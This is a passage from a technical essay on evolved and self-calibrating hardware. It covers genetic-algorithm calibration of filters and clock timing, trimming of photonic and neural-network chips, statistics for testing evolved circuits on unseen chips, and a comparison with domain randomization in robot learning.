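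The laboratory's next chip, the Self-Reconfigurable Analog Array, used designed cells of this sort. Zebulum, Mojarradi and colleagues (2007), in *Self-Reconfigurable Analog Arrays*, explain that custom analogue chips for space are expensive and slow to develop, while commercial reconfigurable ones offer few kinds of component and are qualified only from −55 to 125 °C. The new array was meant to provide more kinds of analogue cell and correct itself at temperatures down to −180 °C. Keymeulen, Stoica and colleagues (2008), in *Self-Reconfigurable Analog Array Integrated Circuit Architecture for Space Applications*, describe its built-in genetic algorithm engine, which compensates for temperature drift.

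Using the array makes the resulting circuit more predictable but removes the chance of discovering an unusual one. A failed search on the FPTA-2 may produce no recognisable circuit, whereas a failed search over the settings of a designed amplifier is more likely to produce a poorly tuned amplifier that may still be of some use. Engineers can also measure each type of cell before launch to find out how far its settings can compensate.

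According to Sekanina, an early NASA goal was more than 200 hours of operation between −180 and 120 °C, with a dose of 300 krad. Keys and Watson, in *Radiation Hardened Electronics for Extreme Environments*, later planned 1,000 hours of life tests at the temperature extremes and tests combining radiation with a temperature of −180 °C. These tests would have addressed several gaps in the liquid nitrogen experiments.

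But the same NASA project was developing fixed circuits in silicon-germanium, a semiconductor that performs well in the cold. The planned tests for these circuits covered −180 to 120 °C, at least 300 krad and the same 1,000 hours, plus 100 temperature cycles. If a fixed circuit can meet those targets, the main reason left for reconfiguration is unanticipated damage, and reconfiguration has to be useful enough to justify the extra area of the array's switches, converters and search engine.

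Keymeulen was still presenting the FPGA-controlled analogue chip in a 2010 talk, *Self-repairing and tuning reconfigurable electronics for space*. The talk also covered an evolutionary algorithm that made miniature gyroscopes more sensitive by tuning them in place. It is unclear whether the array met its targets or ever flew on a spacecraft.

*Hierarchical Strategies for Efficient Fault Recovery on the Reconfigurable PAnDA Device* (Trefzer, Lawson and colleagues, 2016) presents in-place repair strategies for a chip that allows finer changes than an ordinary FPGA. The strategies work without information about what has failed or where, which saves the circuitry and time that diagnosis would require. But without a diagnosis, a system may replace a good configuration because of a brief hot spell, so it should keep the old one.

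## Calibrating each chip after manufacture

Tuning a designed circuit is also useful before a chip leaves the factory. Engineers add a few adjustable elements to a conventional design, such as amplifiers whose current depends on a stored number. Once a chip is made, a genetic algorithm (a common kind of evolutionary algorithm that combines candidate solutions as well as mutating them) searches for the numbers that make that chip meet its specification, and the chip keeps those settings.

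The genotype holds only these settings, so evolution can't produce a circuit like Thompson's tone discriminator. Because the settings are fixed, changes in temperature and the chip's ageing remain a problem.

### The mobile-phone filter

The Electrotechnical Laboratory, now part of Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), applied this calibration to the intermediate-frequency filter in mobile phones. A receiver shifts the incoming radio signal down to a fixed lower frequency, where the filter passes the wanted channel and blocks neighbouring ones. The band is narrow, so small component errors can ruin the filter.

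This filter, like the one the Jet Propulsion Laboratory retuned in the cold, is made from capacitors and adjustable amplifiers. Manufacturing shifts the capacitances and the amplifiers' output per volt, but changing the currents in the amplifiers can compensate for both. Simulations in 1998 suggested that a genetic algorithm could bring 95 percent of chips within the specification.

Murakawa, Adachi and colleagues (2003), in *An AI-calibrated IF filter*, report that the finished chip did slightly better, with a yield of 97 percent. The filter works between 440 and 470 kHz and takes a few seconds per chip to calibrate. It takes up 63 percent less area and uses 26 percent less power than commercial filters with the same topology and manufacturing process.

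The smaller area matters as much as the yield. Random differences between two neighbouring transistors are roughly inversely proportional to the square root of their area, so designers of precise analogue circuits usually make them large. If every component shrank to 37 percent of its original area, these differences would grow by a factor of about 1.6, and calibration would have to correct the larger differences. Smaller capacitors also need less current to charge at the same speed, which probably accounts for much of the power saving.

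The group had similar success with a microwave mixer, the part of a receiver that shifts the signal's frequency. A mixer also picks up an unwanted "image" frequency, which the circuit has to suppress. In *Application of Evolvable Hardware Technique for a Microwave Circuit*, Kasai, Sakanashi and colleagues compared tuning by a genetic algorithm with tuning by an engineer. The engineer reached an image rejection of 55 decibels. The algorithm reached 69.7, which leaves the image about 29 times weaker than the engineer's tuning did.

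### How many steps a chip needs

Calibrating a chip with a single setting takes only simple arithmetic. Consider a hypothetical filter with a target centre frequency of 455 kHz, a tolerance of ±1 kHz, and a setting that moves the centre frequency by 2 kHz per step. Suppose four chips differ as much as the ring oscillators on Whitley and colleagues' four boards, which ranged from 2.2 percent below their average frequency to 3.5 percent above it.

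| Chip | Error | Centre before | Steps | Centre after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.2% | 444.8 kHz | +5 | 454.8 kHz |
| 2 | −0.8% | 451.4 kHz | +2 | 455.4 kHz |
| 3 | −0.4% | 453.0 kHz | +1 | 455.0 kHz |
| 4 | +3.5% | 470.8 kHz | −8 | 454.8 kHz |

Calibration brings all four chips within tolerance, where none was before. A step of 2 kHz is just small enough, because the permitted range is also 2 kHz wide and a larger step could skip over it. Four bits can store settings from −8 to +7, which is enough for any chip between 440 and 472 kHz. Chip 4 is close to the edge of that range, and a fifth bit would be a small addition that would give more margin.

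Like the single bias voltage in the previous section, this example doesn't need a genetic algorithm. The tester measures the frequency once, divides the error by 2 kHz and rounds. A real filter is harder to calibrate because it has many interacting settings and has to meet gain limits across a whole band.

### Adjusting the clock

The same treatment suits clock skew, a timing problem in digital chips. The clock tick should reach every register (a group of flip-flops) at the planned moment, but manufacturing differences make it arrive early at some and late at others. As a result, a register can store a value before the logic has finished calculating it.

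In *Post-fabrication clock-timing adjustment using genetic algorithms*, Takahashi, Kasai and colleagues (2004) put programmable delay circuits into the clock lines. Each circuit converts a stored number to a voltage that sets how long the clock signal is delayed, in steps that can be smaller than 30 picoseconds.

Clock delays can raise the clock speed as well as cancel skew. In *Evolvable Hardware Applications*, Higuchi gives the example of three consecutive blocks of logic that take 800, 1,000 and 600 picoseconds. Because of the slowest block, the clock period could normally be no shorter than 1,000 picoseconds. If the clock tick reaches the register after that block 200 picoseconds late, the block gets its 1,000 picoseconds even with a period of 800. The last block then has 600 picoseconds, exactly the time it takes. The clock runs 25 percent faster without any change to the gates.

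Ignoring setup time, a block with delay d between registers i and j works if

where T is the clock period and Dᵢ and Dⱼ are the delays added to the two registers' ticks. Adding up this condition for all three blocks cancels the delay of each inner register. If the first and last registers have no added delay, 3T must be at least 2,400 picoseconds, so 800 is the shortest possible period. Adjustment can share time between fast and slow blocks but can't create any. The same limit applies to a feedback loop, whose blocks can run no faster than their average.

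The group tested the method on two circuits designed for 1 GHz, a multiplier with 44 delay circuits and a memory test pattern generator with 52. For each chip, the algorithm started with 50 candidate lists of delays and improved them over 20 generations, which took about 1,000 tests. Testing every combination of 44 delays would take over 500 years, even with only two choices per delay and one millisecond per test.

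Higuchi gives the share of pattern-generator chips that worked at each clock speed and supply voltage:

| Clock | Adjustment | 0.8 V | 0.9 V | 1.0 V | 1.1 V | 1.2 V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 GHz | Before | 0% | 40% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.25 GHz | After | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.4 GHz | Before | 0% | 0% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| 1.4 GHz | After | 30% | 60% | 80% | 100% | 90% |

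At 1.4 GHz, fewer adjusted chips worked at 1.2 volts than at 1.1, although a higher voltage makes gates faster. This may be because the search failed on one chip. All the yields are multiples of 10 percent, so the sample may have been as small as ten.

AIST (2003) announced clock speeds up to 25 percent higher and a 54 percent cut in power from lowering the supply from 1.2 to 0.8 volts. The power cut is real, but the adjustment was not responsible for all of it. At the design speed of 1 GHz, every pattern generator worked at 0.8 volts without adjustment. At 1.25 GHz, every chip worked at 1.0 volt without adjustment, so the adjustment was responsible only for the step from 1.0 to 0.8 volts. Power is roughly proportional to the square of the voltage, so that step cuts power by about 36 percent. The rest of the saving came from the ordinary safety margin in the supply voltage.

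The adjustment also saved the designers work, because they no longer had to balance the clock so carefully. For a memory controller, Higuchi puts the design effort at 86 person-days instead of 109.

### From 50 delays to 1,031

A genetic algorithm can fail to find good settings when there are too many to adjust. Susa, Murakawa and colleagues (2007), in *Speeding Up Technique for Post-fabrication Clock-timing Adjustment of Digital LSIs*, simulated 100 copies of an image-compression circuit with 1,031 flip-flops and allowed 3,000 tests per chip. When the algorithm adjusted the delays of all the flip-flops, the yield hardly improved.

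The researchers adjusted only the flip-flops at the ends of the tightest paths, which they chose using the design software's estimates of how long each path takes. At 0.85 volts, adjusting all 1,031 delays raised the yield by only about 10 percentage points, but adjusting 100 or 300 of them raised it to about 80 percent.

The second change was to start the search near the designed timing. The earlier method drew each initial delay at random, with every value equally likely. If the values cover the whole permitted range, from −504 to 576 picoseconds, the difference between two delays has a standard deviation of about 440 picoseconds, which is enough to break many paths that worked before. Susa and colleagues drew the values from a bell curve centred on the design, with a standard deviation of 72 picoseconds, which reduces the standard deviation of the difference to about 100. With 300 adjustable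 delays at 280 MHz, a speed at which almost no chip worked without adjustment, this raised the yield from about 15 to about 90 percent. With 100 delays the change made little difference, probably because 100 were too few to correct every chip.

The simulator checked only whether signals arrived in time. A late tick also makes a hold-time violation more likely, in which new data reaches a register before the register has stored the old data. The simulated yields may therefore be somewhat too high. But the group later made a chip with 1,031 delay circuits, and the chip used over 15 percent less power but took up 5 percent more area.

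### Test time and extra area

Higuchi estimates the adjustment time at 0.94 seconds per chip. Loading settings, running the tests and reading the results took 0.06 seconds of that, and the computer spent the rest preparing candidates and calculating fitness. A faster computer would shorten this, as would preparing candidates for one chip while the tester handles another. At 0.94 seconds each, a million chips would occupy one tester for 11 days, or 35 days at the 3 seconds per chip that Susa and colleagues allow.

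The delay circuits add 4 percent to the chip's area. If cost is proportional to area and the only benefit is a higher yield, adjustment can't pay for itself when the yield already exceeds about 96 percent, even if it fixes every faulty chip. Above that yield, it also has to allow a faster clock, a lower voltage or smaller components, as it did in the phone filter. The chip also needs a way to store its settings when the power is off, or another device has to load them at each start.

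A chip can pass calibration on the tester and still fail in use. If the test data never send a signal down the slowest path, the score stays perfect even when that path is too slow. A filter with the right gain at 440, 455 and 470 kHz may have the wrong gain between those frequencies. The tester's signals must also be clean. The dissertation *On-Chip Analog Circuit Design Using Built-In Self-Test* puts test equipment for radio circuits on the chip and uses an optimisation algorithm to remove unwanted frequencies from the test signal. Its signal generator kept them 59 to 70 decibels below the test signal between 150 and 850 MHz.

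The load on a chip can also differ between the tester and actual use. Higuchi describes a calibration method for computer cables that avoids this problem by using the actual cable. One device sends a test signal, the device at the other end scores the waveform it receives and returns the score, and a genetic algorithm uses the scores to adjust the transmitter. With this method, a FireWire cable carried data four times as fast over twice the distance.

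### Drift after calibration

Warming can quickly push a calibrated filter out of tolerance. Suppose the made-up filter's centre frequency rises by 0.01 percent per degree. Chip 2 starts at 455.4 kHz and leaves the tolerance after warming by less than 15 degrees, while chip 1, which starts slightly low, stays within it for about 26 degrees. Finer adjustment steps would put both chips near the middle of the tolerance, but each could then warm or cool by only 22 degrees before leaving it. A wider temperature range needs a more stable circuit, a looser specification or another calibration.

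The clock example has no margin, because each of the three blocks gets exactly the time it needs. The chip fails as soon as one gate slows down. A genetic algorithm that stops at the first working candidate may well find such a setting. In *Post-fabrication Clock-timing Adjustment for Digital LSIs Ensuring Operational Timing Margins*, Susa, Murakawa and colleagues therefore proposed a version that reserves some time for changes in the environment, and it still raised the yield in simulation. A simple way to get a margin is to calibrate with a faster clock than the product will use. If the algorithm finds delays that work at 1.3 GHz and the product runs at 1.25 GHz, every block has about 31 picoseconds to spare.

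Some analogue filters correct drift continuously with a replica circuit. The chip has a spare copy of one of the filter's integrators, which it charges for 100 nanoseconds, timed by an accurate external clock. It then compares the resulting voltage with a reference to determine one bit of a five-bit setting. After five rounds, it applies the setting to every integrator in the filter. This takes less than a millionth of the time a search takes, but it corrects only the error that all the integrators share. A factory calibration could correct the differences between them.

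A replica also has to age like the circuit it represents. In Cetin and colleagues' ageing test, the ring oscillator and the delay sensor responded very differently, so one kind of circuit can be a poor monitor for another.

### Calculating the correction instead of searching for it

Genetic algorithms had a great advantage for adjusting clock timing because they needed only the chip's outputs. Susa and colleagues note that other algorithms can calculate good delays directly, but they require measuring the delays inside each finished chip, which would take too much time and money. Where engineers can measure each element separately, direct calculation becomes practical and evolution is largely unnecessary.

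*Post-fabrication trimming of a 1024-pixel, single-photon counting, Microwave Kinetic Inductance Detector array* (2026) describes a light detector in which each pixel is a small resonator with its own frequency. The frequencies should be evenly spaced so that the readout can tell the pixels apart. After measuring the resonances, the experimenters calculated new, evenly spaced targets in the same order as the measured frequencies. This kept the corrections small, because no pixel had to return to its original design frequency. They then shortened each pixel's capacitor by the calculated amount, without any search.

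Chips that process light instead of electricity need similar corrections because a tiny error in a light path changes how two beams combine. *Lossless, Non-Volatile Post-Fabrication Trimming of PICs via On-Chip High-Temperature Annealing* (2025) describes a permanent correction made by briefly heating part of the light path. The experimenters picked 15 optical switches at random from one wafer and set five to each of three states, regardless of their starting states. In *Ion-Implanted Silicon Nanoregions Enable Ultra-Low-Loss Trimming of Cladded Photonic Integrated Circuits* (2026), automated trimming reduced the average variation in a photonic circuit's outputs from 78.5 to 5.9 percent. The trimmed response stayed stable for four months under ordinary room conditions, which is encouraging but a mild test for a correction that has to last for years.

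Permanent trimming needs no memory, and a power cut can't erase it. But any trimming error caused by a bad measurement is also permanent, and the chip can't easily adjust itself later.

### Neural networks trained on their own chip

Analogue neural-network chips now have the most adjustable elements. They store each weight as a physical quantity, such as the conductance of a memory device, and calculate by adding currents. Engineers usually train the network in software and copy the weights to the chip, where manufacturing differences change their effect.

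Some of these errors are the same on every chip, so designers can deal with them once. *Hardware-Aware Model Design and Training of Silicon-based Analog Neural Networks* (2026) includes a model of the circuit's distortions in the software training, and the network then reaches the accuracy of an ideal one. But a model shared by all chips doesn't show which amplifiers on a particular chip have offsets.

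*Hardware-conscious Software Training for Deep Neural Network Inference Accelerator Chips* (2026) therefore proposes a separate software training run for each chip, using the measured offsets of its amplifiers. The study assigned the offsets from an assumed spread, so it hasn't yet tested measuring them, which is the harder half of the procedure. The training also wouldn't correct any error left out of its model of the chip.

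Chip-in-the-loop training uses the physical chip instead of a model of it. *Multi-Level Resistive Synapses for On-Chip Neural Networks* (2026) describes a process in which the chip processes the training examples, the system calculates the error from the chip's real outputs, and a controller adjusts the weights. The training then compensates for any constant fault in the chip that affects the outputs, whether or not anyone has identified it. For the same reason, evolution on a chip could exploit effects missing from a simulator, but here the engineers want weights that suit only one chip.

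*The Reciprocal tau-Cell* (2026) compares copying weights to a circuit with training the circuit in place. With 1.3 millivolts of random mismatch between transistors, copied weights gave a test accuracy of 93.3 percent. With 5 millivolts, which represents smaller transistors, the median accuracy over ten random draws fell to 76.7 percent, and the worst was 53 percent. Training the four worst circuits in place raised their accuracies from 53–63 percent to 88–96 percent. The ten circuits were random draws of mismatch rather than manufactured chips, and only the worst four were trained in place, so the results don't show how much a typical circuit would gain.

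That training used gradients instead of a genetic algorithm. The circuit runs twice for each update, and the two runs together show in which direction to change each weight. A genetic algorithm gets only one score per test, and it had trouble with 1,031 delays when given a few thousand tests. Gradient methods are therefore the natural choice for networks with far more weights. Evolution still makes sense for a few dozen interacting settings when the tester can measure only how well the whole chip works.

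Neither method can remove errors that change from one run to the next, so that noise is worth measuring before calibrating. *An Energy-Efficient Adiabatic Capacitive Neural Network Chip* (2025) reports running five randomly chosen chips ten times each. The standard deviation of each chip's classification rate was below 0.14 percent. If such a chip had a larger error, almost all of it would be repeatable, and calibration could in principle correct it.

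Drift also affects neural networks in analogue hardware. *Lock-in EP* (2026) notes that an initial correction doesn't guarantee long-term performance, because devices drift and fail, and proposes a training method that the hardware can run on itself whenever its accuracy drops. Wear limits how often it can retrain. *Multi-Level Resistive Synapses* puts the life of the memory devices at roughly a million to a billion writes. If one training run rewrites each device 100,000 times, a device at the low end of that range would wear out after ten runs. A device that only stores finished weights could last almost indefinitely.

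## Checking a circuit on chips and conditions it was not evolved on

Each of these methods selects a circuit because it did well in certain tests, and those results are weak evidence that it will do well on other chips or in other conditions. Thompson's first run tested 250,000 candidates, and a candidate could score well through a quirk of the chip or the measurement as well as through a sound design. If operating conditions are training cases, as Gordon and Bentley treat them, the usual precaution from machine learning applies, which is to keep some cases out of training and use them only for the final test.

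For evolved hardware, this means setting aside chips, positions, temperatures and supply voltages before the run begins. Testing a new position needs no extra hardware if the chip has room. *Experiments on autonomous Boolean networks* (2013) notes that two unclocked circuits with the same layout can behave somewhat differently in different regions of one FPGA. Thompson evolved his circuit in a 10 by 10 corner of the chip, which left plenty of other positions to try. Whitley and colleagues evolved their circuits in a 6 by 16 block, the largest contiguous one on their iCE40, so they had nowhere else to put a whole circuit.

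The circuit is also worth checking with a measuring instrument that was not used during evolution. The fitness test for Whitley and colleagues' evolved oscillator counted a pulse each time the output voltage rose back past 2.0 volts. On an oscilloscope, the output stayed high and dipped at irregular intervals, and a receiver with a different threshold might count a different number of pulses.

Held-out chips no longer give an unbiased test once a designer uses them to choose between circuits. Suppose 20 evolved circuits each fail on half of all chips, and the designer tries them all on five held-out ones. Each circuit has a 3 percent chance of passing on all five, but if the circuits fail independently, the chance that at least one passes is about 47 percent. The designer then needs to test the chosen circuit on five new chips.

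Even a circuit re-evolved in place on a spacecraft needs to be tested with inputs that the search didn't use. Gordon and Bentley report that Stoica and colleagues considered the lack of such testing a reason to keep evolution out of critical spacecraft control systems.

### How many chips to test

If a circuit fails on a share p of all chips, the chance that it passes on n randomly chosen ones is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit on p is the value that makes this chance 5 percent:

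If the true failure rate were above this limit, a clean result would occur less than 5 percent of the time. For large n, the limit is close to 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this shortcut to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, provided they have more than 30 cases. For five chips it gives 60 percent, which is too pessimistic, so small samples need the exact formula:

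| Unseen chips, all passing | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

Most of the transfer tests in this field belong in the first few rows. Trefzer's logic gates worked on two other FPTAs, and Sekanina's NOR gate worked on one. Trefzer tested the best circuits from 300 runs, which is good evidence that such gates usually transfer between those three chips, but the sample still includes only two new chips.

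Failures can be informative in much smaller numbers than successes. Whitley and colleagues' oscillator failed on all three new boards. If the boards were a random sample, the 95 percent lower confidence limit on its failure rate is 0.05^(1/3), or 37 percent, so this circuit was almost certainly useless as a product.

Chip makers use the same arithmetic. Under JEDEC's *Stress-Test-Driven Qualification of Integrated Circuits* (2009), a standard from the semiconductor industry's standards body, a maker must test 22 chips with no failures, or 38 with one failure, to show with 90 percent confidence that at most 10 percent of chips are defective. For a limit of 1 percent, the numbers are 230 and 389.

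All these figures assume that the chips tested are a random sample of those the circuit will run on. Chips from one production lot are not, because they went through the same equipment at about the same time and share many of its deviations. Suppose one lot in ten has slow transistors, and the circuit fails on every chip from such a lot. A designer who tests 300 chips from a single lot has a 90 percent chance of seeing no failures, and would then conclude that at most 1 percent of chips fail, when in fact 10 percent do. Spreading the 300 chips over three lots still leaves a 73 percent chance of missing the problem.

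JEDEC asks for samples from at least three nonconsecutive lots, where applicable. It also lets a maker use data from similar circuits made in the same process, but such data is unlikely to exist for an unclocked evolved circuit. Buying a few boards at a time, from different sellers and with different date codes, is a cheap improvement on ordering a single box.

Choosing the slowest and fastest chips makes the test harder, and a failure on one of them is worth knowing about. But those chips aren't a random sample, so they shouldn't count towards n.

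### Failures between the tested extremes

Unlike most clocked digital circuits, an unclocked analogue circuit can pass at both ends of a temperature range and fail in the middle.

The width of the failing region determines how close together the tests must be. Suppose a circuit compares two path delays and fails when they are within 0.1 nanoseconds of each other. If warming lengthens one delay by 0.01 nanoseconds per degree and shortens the other by the same amount, the difference changes by 0.02 nanoseconds per degree, and the circuit fails over a range of 10 degrees. Tests 20 degrees apart have an even chance of missing that range, while at least two tests will fall within it if they are 5 degrees apart.

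Testing a circuit every 5 degrees from 0 to 80 °C, with nine supply voltages at each of the 17 temperatures, takes 153 tests. That is too many to run on every candidate during evolution, but the final circuit needs them only once per chip. If the designer tests all nine voltages before changing the temperature, and each temperature takes five minutes to settle, the waiting comes to 85 minutes. At five seconds each, the tests add about 13 minutes.

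Tests can miss a failing region if it is narrow, and its width isn't known in advance, so it helps to record a quantity that changes before the circuit fails. For the tone discriminator, a plot of the frequency at which the output switches would show the margin shrinking well before the output went wrong for either test tone. The designer can add more tests between neighbouring points where the recorded value jumps.

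It is useful to test randomly chosen combinations as well as the grid, because the 3/n rule applies to them too. If a circuit passes at 300 random combinations of temperature and voltage, it probably fails in at most about 1 percent of that range on that chip. This doesn't guarantee much if the failures lie around room temperature.

The direction of the sweep can also matter. A circuit with feedback may keep working as it cools but fail to start at the same low temperature. The iCE40 oscillator gave its usual output only some minutes after refrigeration, which is a reason to test starting as well as running. The sweep should therefore go both up and down, with the power switched off and on at several points.

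### Changes that take longer than a fitness test

Even at a constant temperature, a circuit can work for a long time and then suddenly behave differently. Rosin, Rontani and colleagues (2014), in *Transient scaling and resurgence of chimera states*, showed this with oscillators built from unclocked logic gates on a chip. They connected up to 128 oscillators in a ring, with each one's speed depending on those nearby. The frequencies varied irregularly across the ring and over time until the network collapsed into a nearly synchronised state, with all but about ten oscillators at the same frequency.

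In 1,000 runs with 128 oscillators, the collapse came after between 1 second and 32 minutes, averaging 5.4 minutes. The times fitted a process with a constant chance of collapse per second, so a network that had run for ten minutes was no more likely to collapse in the next second than one that had just started. The collapse would have occurred during a five-second fitness test about 1.5 percent of the time.

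The average time also doubled with every two or three oscillators added to the network. These were designed networks with far more loops than most evolved circuits. But D'Huys, Lohmann and colleagues (2016), in *Super-transient scaling in time-delay autonomous Boolean network motifs*, found temporary behaviour lasting millions to billions of characteristic time scales in very small circuits too, including the repressilator, a ring of three elements that each suppress the next.

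A short test can also miss slower drift in a circuit's frequency. Whitley and colleagues suggest that their one-second test may have been too short to select for a steady frequency, but they also list the steep fitness function and the chip's small transistors as possible causes of the unsteadiness.

Longer tests give more assurance, but only to a limited extent. If n chips run for T hours without a failure, NASA (2023) gives the upper limit on the failure rate per hour as −ln α / (nT), where α is 0.05 for 95 percent confidence. Five chips that run for a week accumulate 840 chip-hours, which gives a limit of 0.0036 failures per hour, so the average time to failure could still be as short as 12 days. To show that fewer than 1 percent of devices will fail in a year, the designer would need about 300 chip-years of operation without a failure.

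Manufacturers shorten such tests by heating the chips. JEDEC's main life test runs 77 chips from each of three lots for 1,000 hours at 125 °C or more, and no chip may fail. Under a common assumption about how heat speeds up wear, this is equivalent to about nine years at 55 °C. Heating is less useful for testing evolved circuits, because they may not work at 125 °C, and no one knows how much sooner heat would bring on a sudden change of behaviour like the one in Rosin and colleagues' network.

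### Analysing how the circuit works

No practical test can rule out rare long-term failures, so the designer needs some understanding of the circuit. Thompson and Layzell showed in 1999 how much could be understood about the original tone discriminator, whose workings had been a mystery.

Thompson and Layzell began by clamping cells, which means reconfiguring them so that their outputs stay constant. They could clamp most of the 100 cells at once without affecting the circuit's output, so those cells needed no further analysis. A few others had no connection to the rest of the circuit, yet clamping them occasionally made the output flicker to the wrong value. A short test could miss such a rare error, so the output needs to be watched for some time after each clamping.

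Next, they drew the remaining cells as ordinary logic gates and found three parts with feedback loops. An AND gate with one input at 0 outputs 0 whatever its other input is. Whenever the tone input was high, gates of this kind broke every loop in two of the parts, and both parts settled into a fixed state within 20 nanoseconds. The third part was a loop that held the output steady.

A 1 kHz tone is high for 500 microseconds in every cycle, so the gates return to the same state a thousand times a second, and a disturbance in the loops cannot build up over minutes or days. Thompson and Layzell therefore concluded that such long-term misbehaviour was highly unlikely. No practical number of fitness tests could have established this.

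Puzzlingly, the output responded correctly to a single pulse within 200 nanoseconds of the pulse ending, although the gates had been inactive for almost the whole pulse. Several checks confirmed the inactivity. Power consumption fell to its idle level during the pulse. Internal signals routed to the chip's pins showed no activity, but this probing sometimes stopped the circuit from working. A flip-flop added to catch very short pulses in the loops caught none.

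Thompson and Layzell then simulated the circuit with many different delays and stray capacitances. The simulation settled as quickly as the real circuit but never told the tones apart. A version they built from separate multiplexer chips, with similar relative delays, also failed. The circuit therefore depended on some property of the FPGA that neither copy included. By contrast, Gordon and Bentley report that a simulation of Thompson and Layzell's later discriminator, which had a clock available, behaved exactly like the real circuit. A designer can use the simulator to study how such a circuit behaves with slower gates or a lower supply voltage.

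Varying the temperature and supply voltage tests a circuit and can also help show how it works. A gradual shift in behaviour, such as the change in the discriminator's frequency threshold, indicates that the circuit relies on an analogue quantity, which may also shift as the chip ages.

The circuit's first ancestor to respond to the tones had an output that oscillated after each pulse, at one of two frequencies depending on the pulse's length. Its predecessor had the same logic diagram but always oscillated at the lower frequency. The two circuits differed in details such as where a cell took an input that it didn't use. In the final circuit, one part still oscillated in two ways, and the other two parts turned the difference into a steady output. The delays of the signals between the parts were critical, which explained why the unconnected cells mattered, since they lay on or next to the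 paths of those signals.

Thompson and Layzell did not establish how the chip retained the length of the pulse. They ruled out circulating pulses, self-heating and metastability, in which a gate hovers between 0 and 1. Their best guess was a slow change of charge on some stray capacitance. The frequent reset applies to the state of the gates, but it may not reset this charge, which could conceivably drift over months. The reset also depends on the input repeatedly going high, so it is worth separately testing the circuit with the input held low for a long time.

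If analysis leaves some doubt, the designer can add a simple monitor that resets the circuit when its output looks wrong. Resetting at fixed intervals is cruder but doesn't require detecting errors. In a circuit that changed behaviour every 5.4 minutes on average, a reset every second would limit each change to less than a second, though it wouldn't make the changes less frequent.

### An order for the tests

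The cheapest tests should come first, since a failure there saves the trouble of doing the rest. The first four need only the chip used for evolution:

| Step | Test | Dependence that a pass makes unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Switch the power off and on, load an unrelated circuit, then reload and retest | Charge or signals left by the previous candidate |
| 2 | Change the measuring instrument and the load | The test equipment |
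| 3 | Move the circuit to other positions | Particular cells and wires |
| 4 | Sweep temperature and voltage in both directions, with restarts | The conditions during evolution, including failures between the extremes |
| 5 | Load the circuit onto unseen chips from several lots | The individual chip |
| 6 | Repeat the sweep on those chips | Combinations, such as a slow chip at a low voltage |
| 7 | Run several chips for days, with long silences in the input | Slow drift and sudden changes that occur every few days or more often |
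| 8 | Clamp cells, trace the feedback loops and compare with a simulation | Rarer changes in the loops, and physical effects missing from the model |

A circuit that fails step 8 may still be acceptable in a product that can tolerate an occasional reset. If a circuit fails step 5, the obvious remedy is to resume evolution with the failing chips included in the fitness test. Those chips are then training cases, so the next version needs new chips for its final test.

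## Comparison with domain randomization in robot learning

A controller trained in a simulator often fails on a real robot, for much the same reason that a circuit evolved on one chip often fails on another. The simulator gets the friction, the motor delays or the camera image slightly wrong, and the controller comes to depend on the error. Domain randomization, a popular remedy, trains the controller in many randomly varied simulations so that it also works in the real world.

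### The same average in both fields

Let ξ stand for the simulator's adjustable parameters, such as masses, friction and delays, and let p(ξ) be the distribution from which the computer draws them. The controller, or policy, is usually a neural network with weights θ. Its return, J(θ, ξ), is the total reward it can expect from one attempt at the task in a simulation with parameters ξ. Training looks for the weights θ that maximise the average return, an objective that the review *Physical AI* (2026) gives in essentially this form:

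At the start of each attempt, or episode, the computer draws a new ξ. The policy tries the task, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts its weights to make well-rewarded actions more likely. After many episodes, the engineers load the policy onto the real robot, often without further training.

A circuit's mean fitness over n conditions, (1/n) × Σ f(c, eᵢ), is the same kind of average:

| Domain randomization | Evolved hardware |
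|---|---|
| Policy weights θ | Circuit c |
| Simulator parameters ξ | Operating condition e |
| Distribution p(ξ) | The conditions in the fitness test and their weights |
| Return J(θ, ξ) | Fitness f(c, e) |
| Real robot | A chip that played no part in evolution |

The closest match in hardware is Hilder's work on logic cells, which also drew its conditions from a model. Thompson's five-chip experiment used the same average but took its conditions from real chips.

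A robot that performs well on average can also fail badly in some cases. The survey *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) describes EPOpt, which optimises the average over the worst cases, much as Milano and Nolfi did for faulty circuits. Another method trains an adversary to push the robot off balance, which resembles Thompson's suggestion of evolving faults alongside the circuits.

### Noise and minimal simulations at Sussex

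Part of the idea comes from the University of Sussex, where Thompson also worked. In 1995, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey, in *Noise and The Reality Gap*, evolved neural-network controllers for the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 5.8 cm across. They fitted their simulator to measurements of the robot, then ran it with no noise, with the measured amount and with double that amount. After five runs per setting, they scored how closely the real robot's behaviour matched the simulation, with 10 as the maximum:

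| Noise in the simulator | Avoiding obstacles | Seeking light |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| As measured | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Double | 6.8 | 5.4 |

The scores are subjective and the samples are small, but two failures are easy to understand. One controller evolved without noise circled the simulated room by turning exactly 90 degrees each time. The real robot never turned by exactly the same angle twice, and it hit things. A light-seeking controller evolved with double noise needed the noise to push both its light sensors over a threshold at once. On the real robot, it jittered from side to side and hardly advanced.

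A controller can depend on noise that is present in every trial. Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, concluded that the simulation should change between trials as well as during them. The designer first lists the few interactions with the world that the behaviour needs, models them roughly and varies them a little from trial to trial. The designer then varies everything else in the simulation so much that a controller can score reliably only by ignoring it.

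Jakobi called the result a minimal simulation. In one task, a Khepera passed a light on its left or right and then had to turn to that side at a T-junction. The simulation represented the junction as two separate corridors. It moved the robot abruptly from the end of the first into the middle of the second, and gave it unreliable readings from the part of the wall where the two would really have met. The program was about 300 lines long. Evolution took about 4 hours, compared with an estimated 17 months on a real robot. The evolved controller succeeded in all 60 real trials, 20 of them in a corridor narrower than any in the simulation.

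In a second task, a robot with a camera had to approach a white triangle and avoid a square under flashing lights. It succeeded in 195 of 200 trials. Controllers evolved on the robot itself were about 80 percent reliable in good lighting and failed completely under the flashing lights. But the comparison isn't entirely fair, because Jakobi also changed the type of neural network. The original type never became reliable in the varied simulation, which shows that too much variation can stop evolution from finding a reliable controller.

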